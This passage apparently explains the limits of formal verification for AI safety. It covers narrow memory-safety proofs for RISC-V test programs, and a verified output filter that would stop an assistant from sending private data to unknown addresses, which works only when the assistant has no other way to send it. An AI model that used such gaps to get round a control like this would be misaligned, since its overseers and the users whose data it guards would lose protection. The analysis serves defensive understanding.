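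The properties in these proofs are narrow. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A rule against memory errors is much the same for every program and requires no model of the outside world, so the project provides little evidence about whether AI could write proofs about medical advice or a robot's movements.

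A verified program could still help enforce some specifications for language models. For example, it could handle all of an assistant's outgoing messages and block private data from going to an unknown address. That rule would hold for every prompt, however the developer trained the model, if the program could recognise private data and the assistant had no other way to send it. The program would not stop the assistant from giving its own user harmful instructions, because no formal rule separates those from harmless ones.
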